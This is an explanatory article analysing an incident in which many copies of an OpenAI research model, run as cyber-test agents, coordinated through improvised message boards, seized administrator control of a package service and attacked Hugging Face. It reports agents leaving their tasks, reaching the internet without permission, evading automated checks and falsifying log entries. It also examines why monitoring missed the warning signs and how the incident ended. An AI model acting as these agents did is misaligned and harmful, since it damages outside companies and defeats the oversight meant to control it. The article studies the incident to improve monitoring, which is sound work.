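If 1,200 agents act independently and each has a 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance that none reports is about 5%. Each agent's chance was therefore probably lower than 0.25%, unless the agents tended to make the same choice. If they did, 1,200 silences are little more evidence than a few would be. The volunteer's dilemma does not explain the silence, because almost none of these agents weighed whether to report. A clear reporting channel would have removed only one of the obstacles.

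The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Many agents had also looked for ways to evade automated checks or falsify their own logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. The size of the attack is more certain than the agents' motives, because the team could trace messages back to the agents that sent them.

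### What OpenAI had switched off and what it missed

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The test agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its products. Anderson, who wrote without the two reports, says OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring. OpenAI says instead that it had a system that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mostly on internal coding work and not on research runs.

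A separate security monitor was running, and people had several chances to notice the problem.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
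| 5 July | The package service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent system | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

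In early July, responders repaired the package service, but the leaders of the incident response did not realise what the messages between agents meant. Rebuilding the service erased the old board but did not change how the models tended to behave. About a day after the tests resumed, agents had set up two new boards, and the agent that founded the main one did not know about the other.

Some of the damage also outlasted the agents that caused it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator control. A fault can therefore persist through files after an operator replaces every agent and the model.

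Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after studying this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.

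### Did copies turn together, or find each other?

Anderson argues that groups of AI agents can be dangerous even if the underlying model has no lasting hidden goal, because copies of a model tend to misbehave in the same situations. The trigger could spread from agent to agent, or it could be in something they all use, such as a codebase. Much of the worry about misbehaving AI concerns a model that does have such a goal and behaves well until it sees an opportunity. If Anderson is right, evidence that a model has no such goal would not show that a thousand copies of it are safe.

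A later OpenAI experiment supports the claim that the situation affects how models behave. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the software and standing instructions from its products, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell, with the largest drop exceeding a factor of 100. The result is preliminary and comes from the developer. Anderson also cites a case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of the model coordinated across test runs through public code repositories.

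Alternatively, the agents that joined the board may already have been trying to cheat. Anderson raises this possibility, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was looking for a way around its task. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

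The board's growth fits this explanation too. It gained 53 posting agents in its first three hours and 23 more in the next three. If members had been recruiting outsiders, growth should have sped up as the board filled. Instead, the large increases came when OpenAI launched more agents. Most agents never joined. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 were at most 6% of them, although the larger total includes agents on other models and with smaller budgets.

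Selection thus explains much about which agents came to the board, but less about their behavior there. Many agents risked their own tasks to gather information for others, which an agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to do. One agent justified continuing the attack by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". The jump in participation on 11 July is harder to interpret. Selection cannot explain its timing, because the agents involved were already on the board, but a new opportunity can explain it.

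Training is the third part of the explanation. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, sometimes earning rewards for it. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents also rose sharply. So the copies shared a lasting habit of looking for forbidden routes and for help when a task seemed impossible. This habit and the impossible tasks were a common cause that made many agents ready to cheat, and by exchanging discoveries they turned that readiness into an attack.

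This kind of habit is not a hidden goal. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak reasoning about hiding it from humans, though they could not rule out stronger cases. On this point the evidence favours Anderson. He also expects such groups to drift towards more ambitious aims, but these agents were still trying to pass a test, by increasingly extreme means.

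The transcripts can't show how much contact between agents contributed to the intrusion, because they came from agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, with no comparison group. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied also lacked one. OpenAI could give copies of a model the same impossible tasks and budgets in a closed simulation, and let a random half read a message board. If both halves attacked equally often, the board merely brought cheaters together. Agents with solvable tasks should get the same test, to show whether a board can also draw in agents that had no reason to cheat.

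### What ended each incident

Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many of the swarm's agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but do not know which. There is no evidence that anyone was trying to stop the attack. Activity fell, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some mistook the lockout for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover.

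Hugging Face, the victim, recognised the attack before OpenAI, the operator, did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days before OpenAI named its own models, Hugging Face announced it had contained the attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's shutdown, about a week after the attack, ended the later activity in its own systems.

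| | AWS outage | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| What showed first | Failed connections, at once | Messages between agents and unusual network traffic, weeks before |
| When the operator found the source | After 50 minutes | About 12 days after the first message on the new boards |
| What stopped it | Repair by hand, less incoming work, restarts, and turning off automatic removal | The unexplained end of many agents, then Hugging Face's lockout |

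AWS noticed its failure immediately because its own customers lost service. The swarm did its worst damage at another company, while OpenAI's products kept working. Inside the tests, the agents ran and used their tools as they would in a healthy test, so a monitor had to read what they wrote or compare their activity across sandboxes to detect the problem.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building software to end a test when nobody responds. This software could repeat AWS's mistake if a faulty monitor controls it, but a false alarm in a test wastes computing time, whereas AWS's health checks removed machines that customers needed. An automatic stop is therefore easier to justify for test agents than for agents that keep a service running.
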